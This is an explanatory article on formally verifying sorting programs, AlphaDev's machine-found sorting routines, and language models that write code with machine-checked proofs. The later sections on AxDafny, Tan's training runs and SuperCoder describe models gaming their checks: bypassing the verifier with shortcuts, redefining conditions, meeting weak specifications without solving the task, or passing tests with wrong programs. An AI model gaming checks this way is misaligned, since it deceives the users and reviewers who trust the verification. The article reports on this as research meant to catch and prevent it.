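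Ips4o, short for in-place super scalar sample sort, is faster still. It divides an array into as many as 256 buckets in a single pass, rather than two parts as quicksort does, which makes better use of a processor's fast memory. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, translated the C++ program into Java, tuned it for speed and verified the result in KeY. They proved the same properties as for dual-pivot quicksort, and also that integers don't overflow. The proof assumes that the program doesn't run out of memory and covers only the single-core version, on arrays of up to 2^31 − 256 items.

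Here, too, trying to prove the program correct revealed a bug. The program never stopped when given an array that repeated one value many times. Textbook quicksort leaves the pivot out of its recursive calls, so each call has fewer items to sort. In ips4o, the values that separate the buckets stay in the buckets. If all the items land in one bucket, the next call has just as many items to sort. The termination proof therefore has to show that at least two items land in different buckets. The C++ original had the same bug, but it doesn't occur under the default settings.

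On large arrays of random integers, the verified program ran 1.33 to 1.83 times as fast as Java's built-in sort on three different processors. It had no such advantage on arrays that were already sorted or nearly sorted, which the built-in sort detects and handles with almost no work. Some of the optimizations made the proof harder. For example, the program chooses a bucket without branching by searching a tree stored in an array, and the researchers had to relate this search to an ordinary binary search that exists only in the proof. Other tuning required little extra proof work, since KeY rechecked the adjusted program almost automatically.

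### What the proofs cost

| Program | Proved to sort? | Proved to terminate? | Running time proved? | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired TimSort | No | Yes | No | 3 person-months, plus about 33 days for two merging methods |
| Dual-pivot quicksort | Yes | Yes | No | About 2 months, plus 2 weeks to prove that the items stay the same |
| Introsort | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2021 | About 100 hours for the 2020 proof |
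| Pdqsort | Yes | Yes | No | About 30 hours, after introsort |
| ips4o | Yes | Yes | No | About 4 person-months |

These figures are only roughly comparable. Lammich had already built the refinement tools, and the pdqsort verification reused much of the work on introsort. The times for dual-pivot quicksort leave out some preparatory work, such as a new lemma about permutations.

The TimSort proof has nearly 3 million steps, and KeY found 99 percent of them automatically. People supplied the other 28,791, mostly to hide irrelevant formulas from the proof search. De Gouw and colleagues estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of these manual steps required ingenuity.

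Finding the right specifications for TimSort's methods, along with the loop invariants, took the most time. The researchers wrote a specification, tried to prove it, and revised it when the proof failed. When they later repeated the proofs in a new version of KeY, with the specifications already written, work that had taken three months took about a week. Experience also made a difference. TimSort has two mirror-image merging methods, one for merging from the left and one from the right. One team verified the first in about 30 days, and a different team verified the second in two and a half days.

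The annotations that guide a proof can also be longer than the program. For ips4o, they take up 2,500 lines, compared with 900 lines of Java. The specification of the sorting method itself is only eight lines long, so someone who wants to know what the proof guarantees has little to read.

Specialists in verification and in fast algorithms collaborated on *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* and considered both kinds of expertise essential. They wrote in 2024 that verification tools for fast languages such as C++ and Rust needed further development.

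### When integers overflow

A valid proof can miss a bug if it treats machine integers as ordinary numbers. The best-known case is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range of positions from `low` to `high`. In ordinary arithmetic, the usual midpoint formula, `(low + high) / 2`, always gives a value between the two ends.

In 2006, Joshua Bloch, who wrote Java's binary search, pointed out that `low + high` can exceed the largest 32-bit integer. If `low` is 1.5 billion and `high` is 1.6 billion, Java computes their sum as −1,194,967,296 and the midpoint as −597,483,648, which is not a valid array index. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem. The bug had been in Java for about nine years, and Jon Bentley had proved the same algorithm correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls*. Lammich notes that many mergesorts had an overflow bug too.

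KeY lets users choose how to treat integers. They can use ordinary arithmetic, which is simple but can "prove" false claims about Java programs. They can also add a proof that no overflow affects the result, or model Java's wraparound exactly, which makes proofs much more laborious. De Gouw and colleagues forbade overflow in most of TimSort and modelled wraparound exactly in the methods that depend on overflow or manipulate individual bits. They found that TimSort's insertion sort would fail if its starting position were 2^31 − 1, since adding 1 would make the position negative. TimSort never calls it with that value, so they strengthened the precondition to exclude it.

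Beckert and colleagues first used ordinary arithmetic to prove that dual-pivot quicksort sorts, then checked for overflow in a separate pass. The code they printed for the sorting proof computes a midpoint as `(left + right) / 2`, the same formula that caused the overflow bug in binary search. They had replaced the library's bit shifts with divisions, which give the same answer only for nonnegative numbers, so the result depends on the overflow pass. KeY could not handle the bit shifts in the index calculation, so they checked that part with another tool, CBMC, after adding a precondition on the array's length.

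Lammich's refinement approach deals with overflow at the step where 64-bit integers replace unbounded integers. For example, pdqsort computes m + 1, where m is the position of the pivot. The earlier proof about lists already shows that m + 1 is at most h, the end of the section being sorted. Since h fits in 64 bits, m + 1 does too.

### Checking compiled code one length at a time

All these proofs apply to source code or LLVM code, which a compiler has to translate. The verification tools for djbsort, a sorting library by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, work on the compiled machine code. Their 2026 documentation describes a check that covers every array of a given length, for 32-bit and 64-bit integers.

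The first tool follows the machine code for an array of, for example, eight items and writes out its operations as one sequence without loops. The second tool simplifies this sequence until only minimum and maximum operations remain. For two items a and b, a correct program reduces to min(a, b) followed by max(a, b). Compiled code rarely has this form. On a 32-bit processor, finding the smaller of two 64-bit numbers takes a combination of subtractions and bit operations, so the tool needs rules for recognising such patterns. A separate script uses an SMT solver to check that the rules are valid.

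By the zero-one principle, lists of zeros and ones would be enough to test the simplified program, but for 1,024 items there are 2^1024 of them. The third tool avoids this by splitting the program into merges, each of which combines two sorted lists into one. To check a merge of three items with five, it needs just four tests:

| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 3 4 5 6 7 |
| 0 1 7 | 2 3 4 5 6 |
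| 0 6 7 | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 5 6 7 | 0 1 2 3 4 |

Four tests are enough because each one covers several pairs of sorted lists of zeros and ones. Suppose every number below some cut-off is replaced with 0 and every other number with 1. Minimum and maximum operations give the same result whether this replacement is made before or after them. As the cut-off rises from 2 to 7, the first list in the second row stays at 0 0 1, while the second list goes from 1 1 1 1 1 to 0 0 0 0 0, passing through all six sorted lists of five zeros and ones. This one test therefore covers six of these pairs. There are 24 ways to pair a sorted list of three zeros and ones with a sorted list of five, and the four rows cover them all. For longer lists, the number of tests grows only in proportion to their length.

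On a server with two processors, the tools verified four versions of the library for every array length from 0 to 1,024 in about 71 minutes. Each result applies to only one length, and checking longer arrays soon takes a lot of memory. Length 8,192 required more than 512 gigabytes.

Verification can fail on correct code. When the developers first tried the tools on code for 32-bit ARM processors, the 64-bit sorts failed verification even for two items, because the tools didn't recognise how the compiler had expressed the minimum. The code was correct, and adding more rules to the tools fixed the problem.

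This approach to verifying djbsort works because the code, like a sorting network, performs a fixed sequence of operations for each input length. It does not extend to TimSort or quicksort, whose steps depend on the data. The current tools cannot verify even some sorting methods with a fixed sequence, because those methods are not built from merges of two lists.

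## Sorting programs found by machine search

Fast library sorts split an array into smaller and smaller parts and leave the smallest to short routines that sort, for example, three to five items. Sorting a large array calls these routines many thousands of times, so programmers have optimized them instruction by instruction. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a learned system, AlphaDev, to search for better routines. It produced programs that no person had designed, with the help of a neural network that does not guarantee correctness. Yet one can prove these programs correct almost entirely by running tests.

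### How AlphaDev searched

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaDev to write assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. Its routines for a fixed number of items use three kinds of instruction, written here with the destination first:

- `mov x y` copies y into x.
- `cmp x y` compares x with y and records whether x is smaller, equal or greater.
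- `cmovl x y` copies y into x only if the last comparison found "smaller". `cmovg` does this for "greater", `cmovle` for "smaller or equal" and `cmovge` for "greater or equal".

Four instructions make a compare-and-swap, which puts two registers in order with the help of a spare register s:

```
mov s r1;  cmp r2 r1;  cmovl r1 r2;  cmovl r2 s
```

The researchers turned programming into a single-player game. Each game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. The game then runs the program on a set of test lists and compares its output with the correctly sorted lists. The reward depends on how well the output matches and on the program's length or running time.

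AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory for each test list. It suggests promising next instructions and predicts the eventual reward, and a tree search uses both to look several instructions ahead. The network is then trained on the finished attempts. Because the network also predicted speed, the researchers had to time less than 0.002 percent of the programs.

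AlphaDev found a program that sorts three items in 17 instructions, where the best human program had 18, and one that sorts five items in 42 instead of 46. Its program for four items matched the human program's 28. The usual program for three items A, B and C loads them into registers, performs three compare-and-swaps and stores the results. AlphaDev's version uses one fewer `mov` in the last compare-and-swap.

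The first compare-and-swap ensures that B ≤ C. The next one compares A with C, puts the larger in last place and leaves the smaller, L, in a spare register. The smaller of L and B then has to go in first place. The usual code copies L there and overwrites it with B if L ≥ B. AlphaDev's code skips the copy, so first place still holds A. If L < B, then L is also smaller than C, and since L is either A or C, it must be A, so the copy would change nothing. If L ≥ B, B overwrites whatever is in first place anyway.

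The researchers rewrote the routines for three, four and five items in C++, and LLVM's standard C++ library adopted them. By their measurements, the new routines cut the time to sort five items by 59 to 79 percent, depending on the processor and the type of number, but cut the time to sort 262,144 items by less than 3 percent at best. Larger arrays of floating-point numbers became slightly slower to sort on one Intel processor. The speedup on short lists came partly from avoiding branches, as human-written sorting networks also do. In *On Nature paper about sorting algorithms*, zeux (2023) found that deleting the extra `mov` did not change the number of processor cycles on an AMD chip. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) removed the short routines from a quicksort, which then ran 7 percent faster on another machine.

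### When a finite test is a proof

A modest number of tests can prove that AlphaDev's fixed-length sorts are correct. These programs do no arithmetic on the items and contain no constants, so everything they write is a copy of an input item. Only comparisons between items determine which copies they make.

The lists (30, 10, 20) and (7, −5, 0) both have their largest item first and their smallest second. Every comparison gives the same result for both, so the program copies items from the same positions to the same places, and if it sorts one list, it sorts the other. One test for each order pattern therefore covers every possible list.

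The patterns must include ties. Three items have 13 patterns: six with no ties, six with exactly two equal items, and one with all three equal. In general, one counts the ways to divide the n positions into k groups of equal items, multiplies by the k! possible orders of the groups, and adds the results for k from 1 to n.

| Items | Lists of zeros and ones | Patterns without ties | All patterns |
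|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 6 | 64 | 720 | 4,683 |
| 7 | 128 | 5,040 | 47,293 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

This argument also works for programs with branches if the branches depend only on comparisons between items and on the length of the list. The program then takes the same path for any two lists with the same pattern. AlphaDev also found a branching program that sorts any list of one to five items, for which 633 tests are enough.

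AlphaDev also found a program that decodes integers stored in Google's Protocol Buffers format about three times as fast as the human version. Testing a small set of inputs doesn't prove this program correct, because it does arithmetic on the input, which can be five bytes long, and there are about a trillion possible five-byte inputs. The researchers checked it on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses.

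### The zero-one principle

Running every candidate program on 4,683 lists noticeably slowed AlphaDev's training to sort six items. The researchers therefore used the zero-one principle, by which lists of zeros and ones are enough to test a sorting network. For six items, this reduces the number of test lists to 64.

The proof relies on each step of a sorting network replacing two items with their minimum and maximum. Let f be a function that never reverses order, meaning that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Then min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)), and the same holds for the maximum. Applying f to every item before running the network therefore gives the same result as applying it afterwards.

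Suppose that a network sorts all lists of zeros and ones but, on some other list, puts a larger item y before a smaller item x. Let f replace every number that is at least y with 1, and every other number with 0. If we apply f to the original list and run the network on the result, the output has a 1 where y was and a 0 where x was. The 1 comes before the 0, which contradicts the assumption that the network sorts all lists of zeros and ones.

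The number of tests is hard to reduce further. *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) cites a 1990 result that recognising a sorting network requires testing nearly all lists of zeros and ones. The djbsort tools need far fewer tests because they accept only programs built from merges.

AlphaDev's programs are not sorting networks, because a conditional move can copy items that had no part in the last comparison. In their supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues show that this can break the principle. They give the following program, which has 26 instructions. Here m1 to m4 are the places in memory that hold the list, and the other letters are registers:

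```
mov p m1;  mov q m2;    mov r m3;    mov t m4
mov u q;   mov v r
cmp u t;   cmovle q t;  cmovge u t
cmp u p;   cmovle t p;  cmovge u p
cmp v q;   cmovge v u;  cmovle r q;  cmovge u q
mov m1 v
cmp u t;   cmovge v t
mov m2 v
cmp t r;   cmovge u r
mov m3 u
cmp r p;   cmovle r p
mov m4 r
```

The program sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones, but turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4). The output is in order, but it has two 2s and no 1.

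The error occurs in the fifth line. On (4, 3, 2, 1), the program has v = 2, q = 3 and u = 1 when it reaches that line. Since 2 is smaller than 3, `cmovge v u` does nothing, and the next line stores the 2 in first place. Replacing every item that is at least 2 with 1, and the remaining item with 0, gives the list (1, 1, 1, 0). Now v and q are both 1, so `cmovge v u` puts the 0 in v, and the program sorts this list correctly.

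To restore the principle, the values in the source and destination of each conditional move must lie between the two values last compared. This rule is needed only where a tie in the comparison would change whether the move happens. Under the rule, if f makes the compared values equal, it also makes the source and destination equal, so the move has no effect whether or not it happens. The program above breaks the rule because u = 1 is outside the range from 2 to 3.

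Checking this condition directly would again require testing all the order patterns. The supplement proves that checking inputs of zeros and ones is enough. On these inputs, whenever the compared values are equal, the source and destination must both hold that value. The program fails on (1, 1, 1, 0) because it compares 1 with 1 while u holds 0. The researchers extended the search from six items to eight by allowing only conditional moves that pass this check, though the rule may exclude some good programs.

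The supplement's proof of the restored principle covers only items in the wrong order, but these programs can also lose items. The same reasoning applies to lost items if each test compares the output with the correct list of zeros and ones. If a program passes every test, its output contains the right number of items at or above every cut-off, so the program must have kept every item.

The theorem does not cover programs with branches. Suppose a program sorts three items correctly, then swaps the last two if the original items satisfied a < b < c. It would turn (1, 2, 3) into (1, 3, 2). A list of zeros and ones cannot contain three different values, so the eight tests would never trigger the swap, but testing the 13 order patterns would.

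### Why ties matter

Ullrich and Hack tested their short sorting routines in yet another way. Their manuscript claims that a program is correct for all inputs if it sorts every permutation of the numbers 1 to n. It gives as the reason that the programs contain no constants and that the order of equal items does not matter. Both premises sound harmless, but in their model every spare register starts at 0, which is in effect a constant. Consider this program for two items, with s = 0 at the start:

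```
cmp r1 r2;  cmovl s r1;  cmovg s r2;  cmovg r2 r1;  mov r1 s
```

| Input | Comparison | s before the last instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | smaller | 1 | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | greater | 1 | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | equal | 0 | (0, 1) |

The program sorts both permutations. When the items are equal, neither conditional move into s happens, and the last instruction replaces an item with 0. On a real processor, s would contain whatever earlier code left there.

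Banning the use of empty registers doesn't rescue the claim. The next program sorts three items using AlphaDev's trick of skipping a copy, but with a small change:

```
mov s r2;  cmp r3 r2;    cmovl r2 r3;  cmovl r3 s
mov s r1;  cmp r3 r1;    cmovl s r3;   cmovl r3 r1
cmp s r2;  cmovg r1 r2;  cmovg r2 s
```

The program sorts all six permutations of 1, 2 and 3, but turns (2, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 2). Before the last line, s and r2 both contain 1, while r1 still contains 2. The tie prevents the last two moves, so the 2 stays in first place. Replacing `cmovg` with `cmovge` in the last line fixes the error.

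This mistake is easy to make. The code that zeux used for timing also has `cmovg` in this position, so it fails on (2, 1, 1) once the reader deletes the extra `mov` as instructed. AlphaDev's 17-instruction program and LLVM's C++ version sort this list correctly. AlphaDev's original tests included ties and would have caught the error.

The faulty program has eleven instructions, the minimum for three items in Ullrich and Hack's model, which leaves out loads and stores. They report 5,602 correct programs of this length, but their test would accept the faulty one, so some of the 5,602 probably fail on ties. The three-item program with conditional moves that they print in full handles ties correctly.

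### How short can a sorting program be?

Ullrich and Hack found their programs with a search that uses no machine learning. The search adds one instruction at a time and tracks the register contents for every permutation of the input at once. It abandons a partial program if, for any permutation, an input value is no longer in any register or too few instructions remain to finish sorting. It also drops a partial program that leaves the registers in the same state as one it has already found.

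This took 97 milliseconds for three items, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five, on what they call a standard notebook. They report that AlphaDev took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17.5 hours on specialised AI processors. The fastest searches also kept only the partial programs that seemed closest to sorting the list. This can miss the shortest programs, but it can't make an incorrect program pass the tests.

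They switched off that rule to find the minimum length of a program that sorts four items. After two weeks, the search had ruled out every program of 19 instructions. There are about 10^38 such programs, so the search had to discard large groups of them at once. A sorting network with five compare-and-swaps uses 20 instructions, so 20 is the minimum. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, the length of both AlphaDev's program and the human one.

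The gap in their test doesn't affect this result, because any correct program must sort the 24 permutations and no 19-instruction program does. The 20-instruction sorting network also handles ties. The result does depend on the search program having no bugs. Cruz-Filipe, Schneider-Kamp and a colleague verified a similar result, that sorting nine items takes at least 25 comparators, using a checker that they had proved correct in Coq.

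Mankowitz and colleagues reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three items. This minimum holds only for the instructions and registers that the search allowed, which were `mov`, `cmp`, `cmovl`, `cmovg` and a single spare register. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) replied with a 14-instruction program that contains a loop and a 15-instruction program that has no branches but does arithmetic on the results of comparisons.

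Neri's 15-instruction program can missort inputs that contain negative numbers. It takes signed integers but relies on a processor flag that reflects unsigned comparison, which treats −1 as a very large number, so it turns (−1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, −1). Testing all 13 order patterns with non-negative numbers would not reveal this error. The order-pattern argument assumes that the program compares numbers the same way as the specification.

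Looking for a general rule behind AlphaDev's savings, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp found that it had followed standard sorting networks and left out copies where a register already held the right value. An SMT solver can check whether omitting a copy is safe by searching for an input that would give the register the wrong value when the program needs it. For seven items, they removed four instructions and AlphaDev removed two, but for five items, they removed three and AlphaDev removed four. They applied the method to networks with up to 128 inputs, compared with AlphaDev's eight.

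To handle networks that large, they proved that searching for counterexamples made of zeros and ones was enough. Like the assembly version of the zero-one principle, this result has a condition. The register must be the one that the previous comparison on the same item used. When they tried other registers, deleting a copy often passed the check with zeros and ones but failed the check with all integers every time.

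### Adding a checker to the search

Most programs do arithmetic or use constants, so passing a fixed set of tests cannot show that they work on every input. Counterexample-guided synthesis adds tests as it runs. A search proposes a program that works on the examples so far, and a verifier looks for any input on which the program breaks its specification. If the verifier finds one, it adds that input to the examples and the search continues. If it proves that no such input exists, the program is correct.

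Suppose the task is to sort two items and the only example is (1, 2). A program that does nothing passes, so the verifier might return (2, 1) as a counterexample. With both examples, the search might produce the five-instruction program that fails on ties. The verifier could then return (5, 5), which that program turns into (0, 5). If the search next produces the ordinary compare-and-swap, the verifier finds no counterexample and the process ends after three examples.

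The verifier rejects (0, 5) only if its specification requires the output to keep all the input items as well as be in order. Zucker's *naive synthesis of sorting networks using z3py* gives a small example in which the verifier compares the sets of values and ignores repeats. Ignoring repeats is harmless there because compare-and-swaps cannot lose items, but conditional moves can.

Ullrich and Hack used counterexample-guided synthesis with an SMT solver to search for a program that sorts three items. The search took 97 minutes when the solver could return any numbers as counterexamples, and 25 minutes when they restricted it to permutations, which excludes ties. Neither version succeeded with four items. They also gave a different solver only some of the permutations of four items. It produced a program in 23 minutes, but that program and all the others it found before the time limit were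 wrong.

A superoptimiser starts with a working program and searches for a faster one that does the same thing. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses pairs of equivalent programs, counts two assembly programs as equivalent if they leave the same results in the chosen output registers for every input. In its example, the original program counts the ones in a binary number with a loop, which the superoptimiser replaces with specialised instructions. A solver can check equivalence by looking for an input on which the results differ. The original program serves as the specification, so its bugs count as correct behaviour. If the original were a sorting routine that dropped repeated numbers, the faster version would have to drop them too.

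STOKE (2013) is a superoptimiser that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that reduce errors or running time. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted its method for comparison with AlphaDev. The adapted search failed to find the shortest sorting programs from scratch, but when it started with a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on three to five items with less computation. AlphaDev did better on programs with branches, where it tried at most 12 million programs while the adapted search tried up to 31 trillion.

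Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) write in *SuperCoder* that the need for formal verification had restricted earlier superoptimisers to small programs without loops. They trained a language model to rewrite assembly programs produced by the GCC compiler at its highest optimisation setting. These programs averaged 130 lines and included loops. The training reward was the rewritten program's speedup if it passed every test, and zero otherwise.

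The trained model's programs passed all their tests in 95 percent of 200 cases, up from 61.4 percent before training. The average speedup was 1.46, counting failed or slower programs as a speedup of 1 because a user could use the compiler's version instead. Wei and colleagues call a program correct if it passes the tests, which on average executed 96.2 percent of its lines. But the original programs came from programming competitions and do arithmetic, so the order-pattern argument does not apply to them. A rewrite could therefore pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs, and the user would not know to use the compiler's version.

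Other recent systems keep the formal check but use a language model for the search. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) applies this approach to loop invariants for existing programs. The model proposes an invariant, and a verification tool reports which conditions fail. The model then writes a step-by-step argument that a failed condition holds. A second model translates the argument into logic so that a checker can find the faulty step, which the first model uses to revise the invariant. A wrong translation may waste an attempt, but it can't make the verification tool accept an incorrect invariant.

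*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) studies how language models learn regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the results, especially when the system clustered them. Regular expressions suit this method because an algorithm can decide whether two of them match the same strings and, if they don't, find a string that only one of them matches. No algorithm can do this for every pair of ordinary programs.

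## Models that write code together with its proof

A language model that writes a program can also write the loop invariants and lemmas that a verifier needs to check it. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "vericoding" for generating both code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given formal specification. Vibe coding, by contrast, generates code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof.

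In vericoding, the same unreliable model writes both the code and its proof. Users can still rely on the proof once a proof checker, which does not use a language model, has verified it.

### Why the author does not matter

The argument has two premises:

1. A checker's verdict depends only on the text it receives, which consists of the specification, the program and the proof.
2. A sound checker accepts a proof only if the program meets the specification on every allowed input.

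Every program the checker accepts therefore meets its specification, even if the model that wrote it is wrong nearly all the time or is trying to deceive the user. A model that typed characters at random would almost never produce a program that passed, but any program that did pass would also meet its specification.

The first premise holds for a verifier such as Dafny, because the formulas it derives from a program do not depend on who wrote the program. The second premise is true by the definition of "sound". The argument does not cover the possibility that a real checker has flaws or that a specification omits something the user wanted.

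Computer scientists were pairing code with proofs long before language models could write code. In 1997 George Necula introduced proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, and so does not have to trust the supplier. Checking the proof takes much less effort than finding it, which is the supplier's job. If someone alters the program in transit, it passes the check only if the attached proof is valid for the altered version.

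Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, applied this idea to models that run on a company's servers. Their prototype attaches preconditions to every operation that touches files, and the model has to write Dafny code that provably satisfies them. In their case study, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to add a file name to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. Its Python version would accept the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder to a system file. In Dafny, the preconditions for joining paths exclude such names. GPT-4's first attempt, which added matching preconditions to its own function, passed verification. Any code that calls the function must therefore rule out such names first.

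That proof covers only safety, so Kamran and colleagues inspected the function themselves to see whether it built the right path. They also checked that its preconditions did not contradict one another. No input satisfies contradictory preconditions, so Dafny would accept any code under them.

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, applies the same reasoning to save reviewers' time. A team reviews and approves the plan for a piece of software, and a proof checked by Verus replaces much of the line-by-line reading of an agent's code. Tests cover the parts that can't be proved.

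### The objection from Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This seems to be an obstacle to generating provably correct code.

No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Given any program M, we can build a new program that runs M, ignores M's result, and then sorts its own input by insertion sort. The new program sorts every list if M halts, and never returns anything if M runs forever. A procedure that could recognise every sorting program could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

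This rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. But a verifier only has to be right when it accepts a program, so that no incorrect program gets through. It may reject a correct program or run out of time on it, and the generator can then discard that program and try another.

In the example, a verifier would reject the combined program without a proof that M halts. The user loses nothing, because plain insertion sort meets the same specification and has a short proof. A generator can choose programs that are easy to prove correct, so it doesn't need to decide correctness for every possible program, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

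Coding agents that write their own code sometimes replace an algorithm that is hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects in Lean, once with the code supplied and once with only the specifications and the functions' signatures. In the five cases where agents made such a replacement, they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the supplied code. Writing their own code did not help agents overall. Out of 172 combinations of agent and project, agents finished 13 only when they wrote the code themselves and 17 only when they received it.

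Discarding every program whose proof fails the check may leave none. It may be impossible for any program to meet the specification, or the model may never find a proof for any of its candidates. Any program that passes is guaranteed to meet the specification, but only experiments can show how many pass.

### Choosing by tests and choosing by proof

Programmers usually select generated code by running tests, but the more candidates they try, the more likely it is that a wrong one passes. If each wrong program has a 1 percent chance of passing all the tests, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 100 wrong programs passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 wrong programs, it is above 99.99 percent.

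The reliability of an accepted program also depends on how often the generator is right. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is correct, 100,000 candidates include 100 correct programs and 99,900 wrong ones. Tests that pass every correct program and 1% of wrong ones would accept all 100 correct programs and about 999 wrong ones, so only about one accepted program in eleven would be correct. A sound checker that accepted only half of the correct programs would accept 50 programs, all correct.

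With a sound checker, a longer search takes more time but does not make the result less reliable. Neither does using several models. A user can give a task to nine models and keep any answer that passes the checker, even if most of the models are usually wrong.

### How the loop works

Most systems repeat a cycle of generation, checking and repair. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe such a system for Dafny and illustrate the language with a method that adds the numbers from 0 to n. One way to specify such a method is:

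```
method AddUpTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
```

Suppose the model's first candidate is this:

```
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    s := s + i;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny cannot prove the postcondition. This can happen because the program is wrong or because the loop needs another invariant, and here both are true. The only invariant does not mention s, so Dafny cannot infer anything about the value of s when the loop ends.

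The model adds `invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)`, and Dafny reports that a pass of the loop might not preserve it. Both i and s start at 0. After one pass, i is 1 and s is still 0, but the invariant requires s to be 1. The loop adds i before increasing it, so it never adds n. For n = 3, it returns 3 instead of 6. The model swaps the two lines in the loop, and Dafny accepts the program.

A system must also prevent the model from bypassing the verifier. Dafny lets programmers assume a statement without proving it, and Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. AxDafny rejects files that use Dafny's shortcuts. It also checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still there, but allows new ones because helper methods need them. This check alone would let the model restrict the allowed inputs by adding a precondition to the main method, so the benchmark's rules also forbid changes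 to the given specification. A second language model checks for tricks that the fixed rules miss, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

If a candidate fails, AxDafny gives the model its previous attempt, the error messages and notes on what it has learned from earlier attempts. The cycle ends when a candidate passes or after 20 attempts.

The error messages make a large difference. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, had models prove Rust programs correct in Verus. On 200 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 20.5 percent with ten independent attempts, and on 48.5 percent when it could use the errors in up to ten rounds of repair. The much weaker GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5 percent with repair.

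Harder proofs also require the model to divide the work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, in which an agent can hand a lemma to another agent, which can delegate in turn. Each agent has its own copy of the project and returns only its result, so dozens of failed attempts do not fill the first agent's limited working memory. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. Ganguly and colleagues did not test the same model without delegation, so it is unclear how much delegation contributes.

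*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) compares two ways of using the same model on a small set of Lean tasks. The model solved 46.2 percent by direct repair and 69.2 percent with a system that also split proofs into smaller goals and revised them.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

Developers can also use the verifier's results to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded kinds of answers more likely. The reward can be 1 if the verifier accepts a program and 0 if it rejects it, so no person has to grade the programs.

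Tan trained open models to write Dafny with a method called group relative policy optimization and some variants of it. The method samples a group of answers to the same task and gives each answer a score, its advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each rejected one about −0.6. If the verifier rejects all eight, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. A model therefore needs to solve some tasks before this training can help it.

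Writing code in verification languages is harder for models because they have seen so little of it. In June 2026, Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only about 120,000 Dafny files. The Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) names the shortage of human-written verified programs as the main reason language models, especially ones with downloadable weights, still struggle with these languages.

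In Tan's first experiment, the reward for verified programs rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. But some tasks had weak specifications, and the model was writing programs that met them without solving the intended problems. Tan removed these tasks and let the model respond to verifier errors over several turns. On the remaining tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

The verifier worked correctly in the first experiment, since the accepted programs met their specifications. Training favours whatever earns the reward. If the reward comes from tests, as in SuperCoder, a model can learn to write wrong programs that pass them. A sound verifier rejects programs that violate their specifications, but a model can still exploit any gap between the specification and what the user wanted.

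Ganguly and colleagues propose producing more training tasks by having one model write statements about existing programs, some of them meant to be false, and another try to prove or refute them. The second model would earn a reward for proving or refuting a statement, and the first would earn one if the result was as intended. They have generated such statements but have not yet trained a model on them.

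### The first large benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications: 7,141 for Lean, 3,029 for Dafny and 2,334 for Verus. They took many from earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software, and used language models to translate specifications between languages. After removing problematic tasks, they tested nine models in September 2025. A model usually had five attempts at each task and was given the checker's errors after each failure.

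| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

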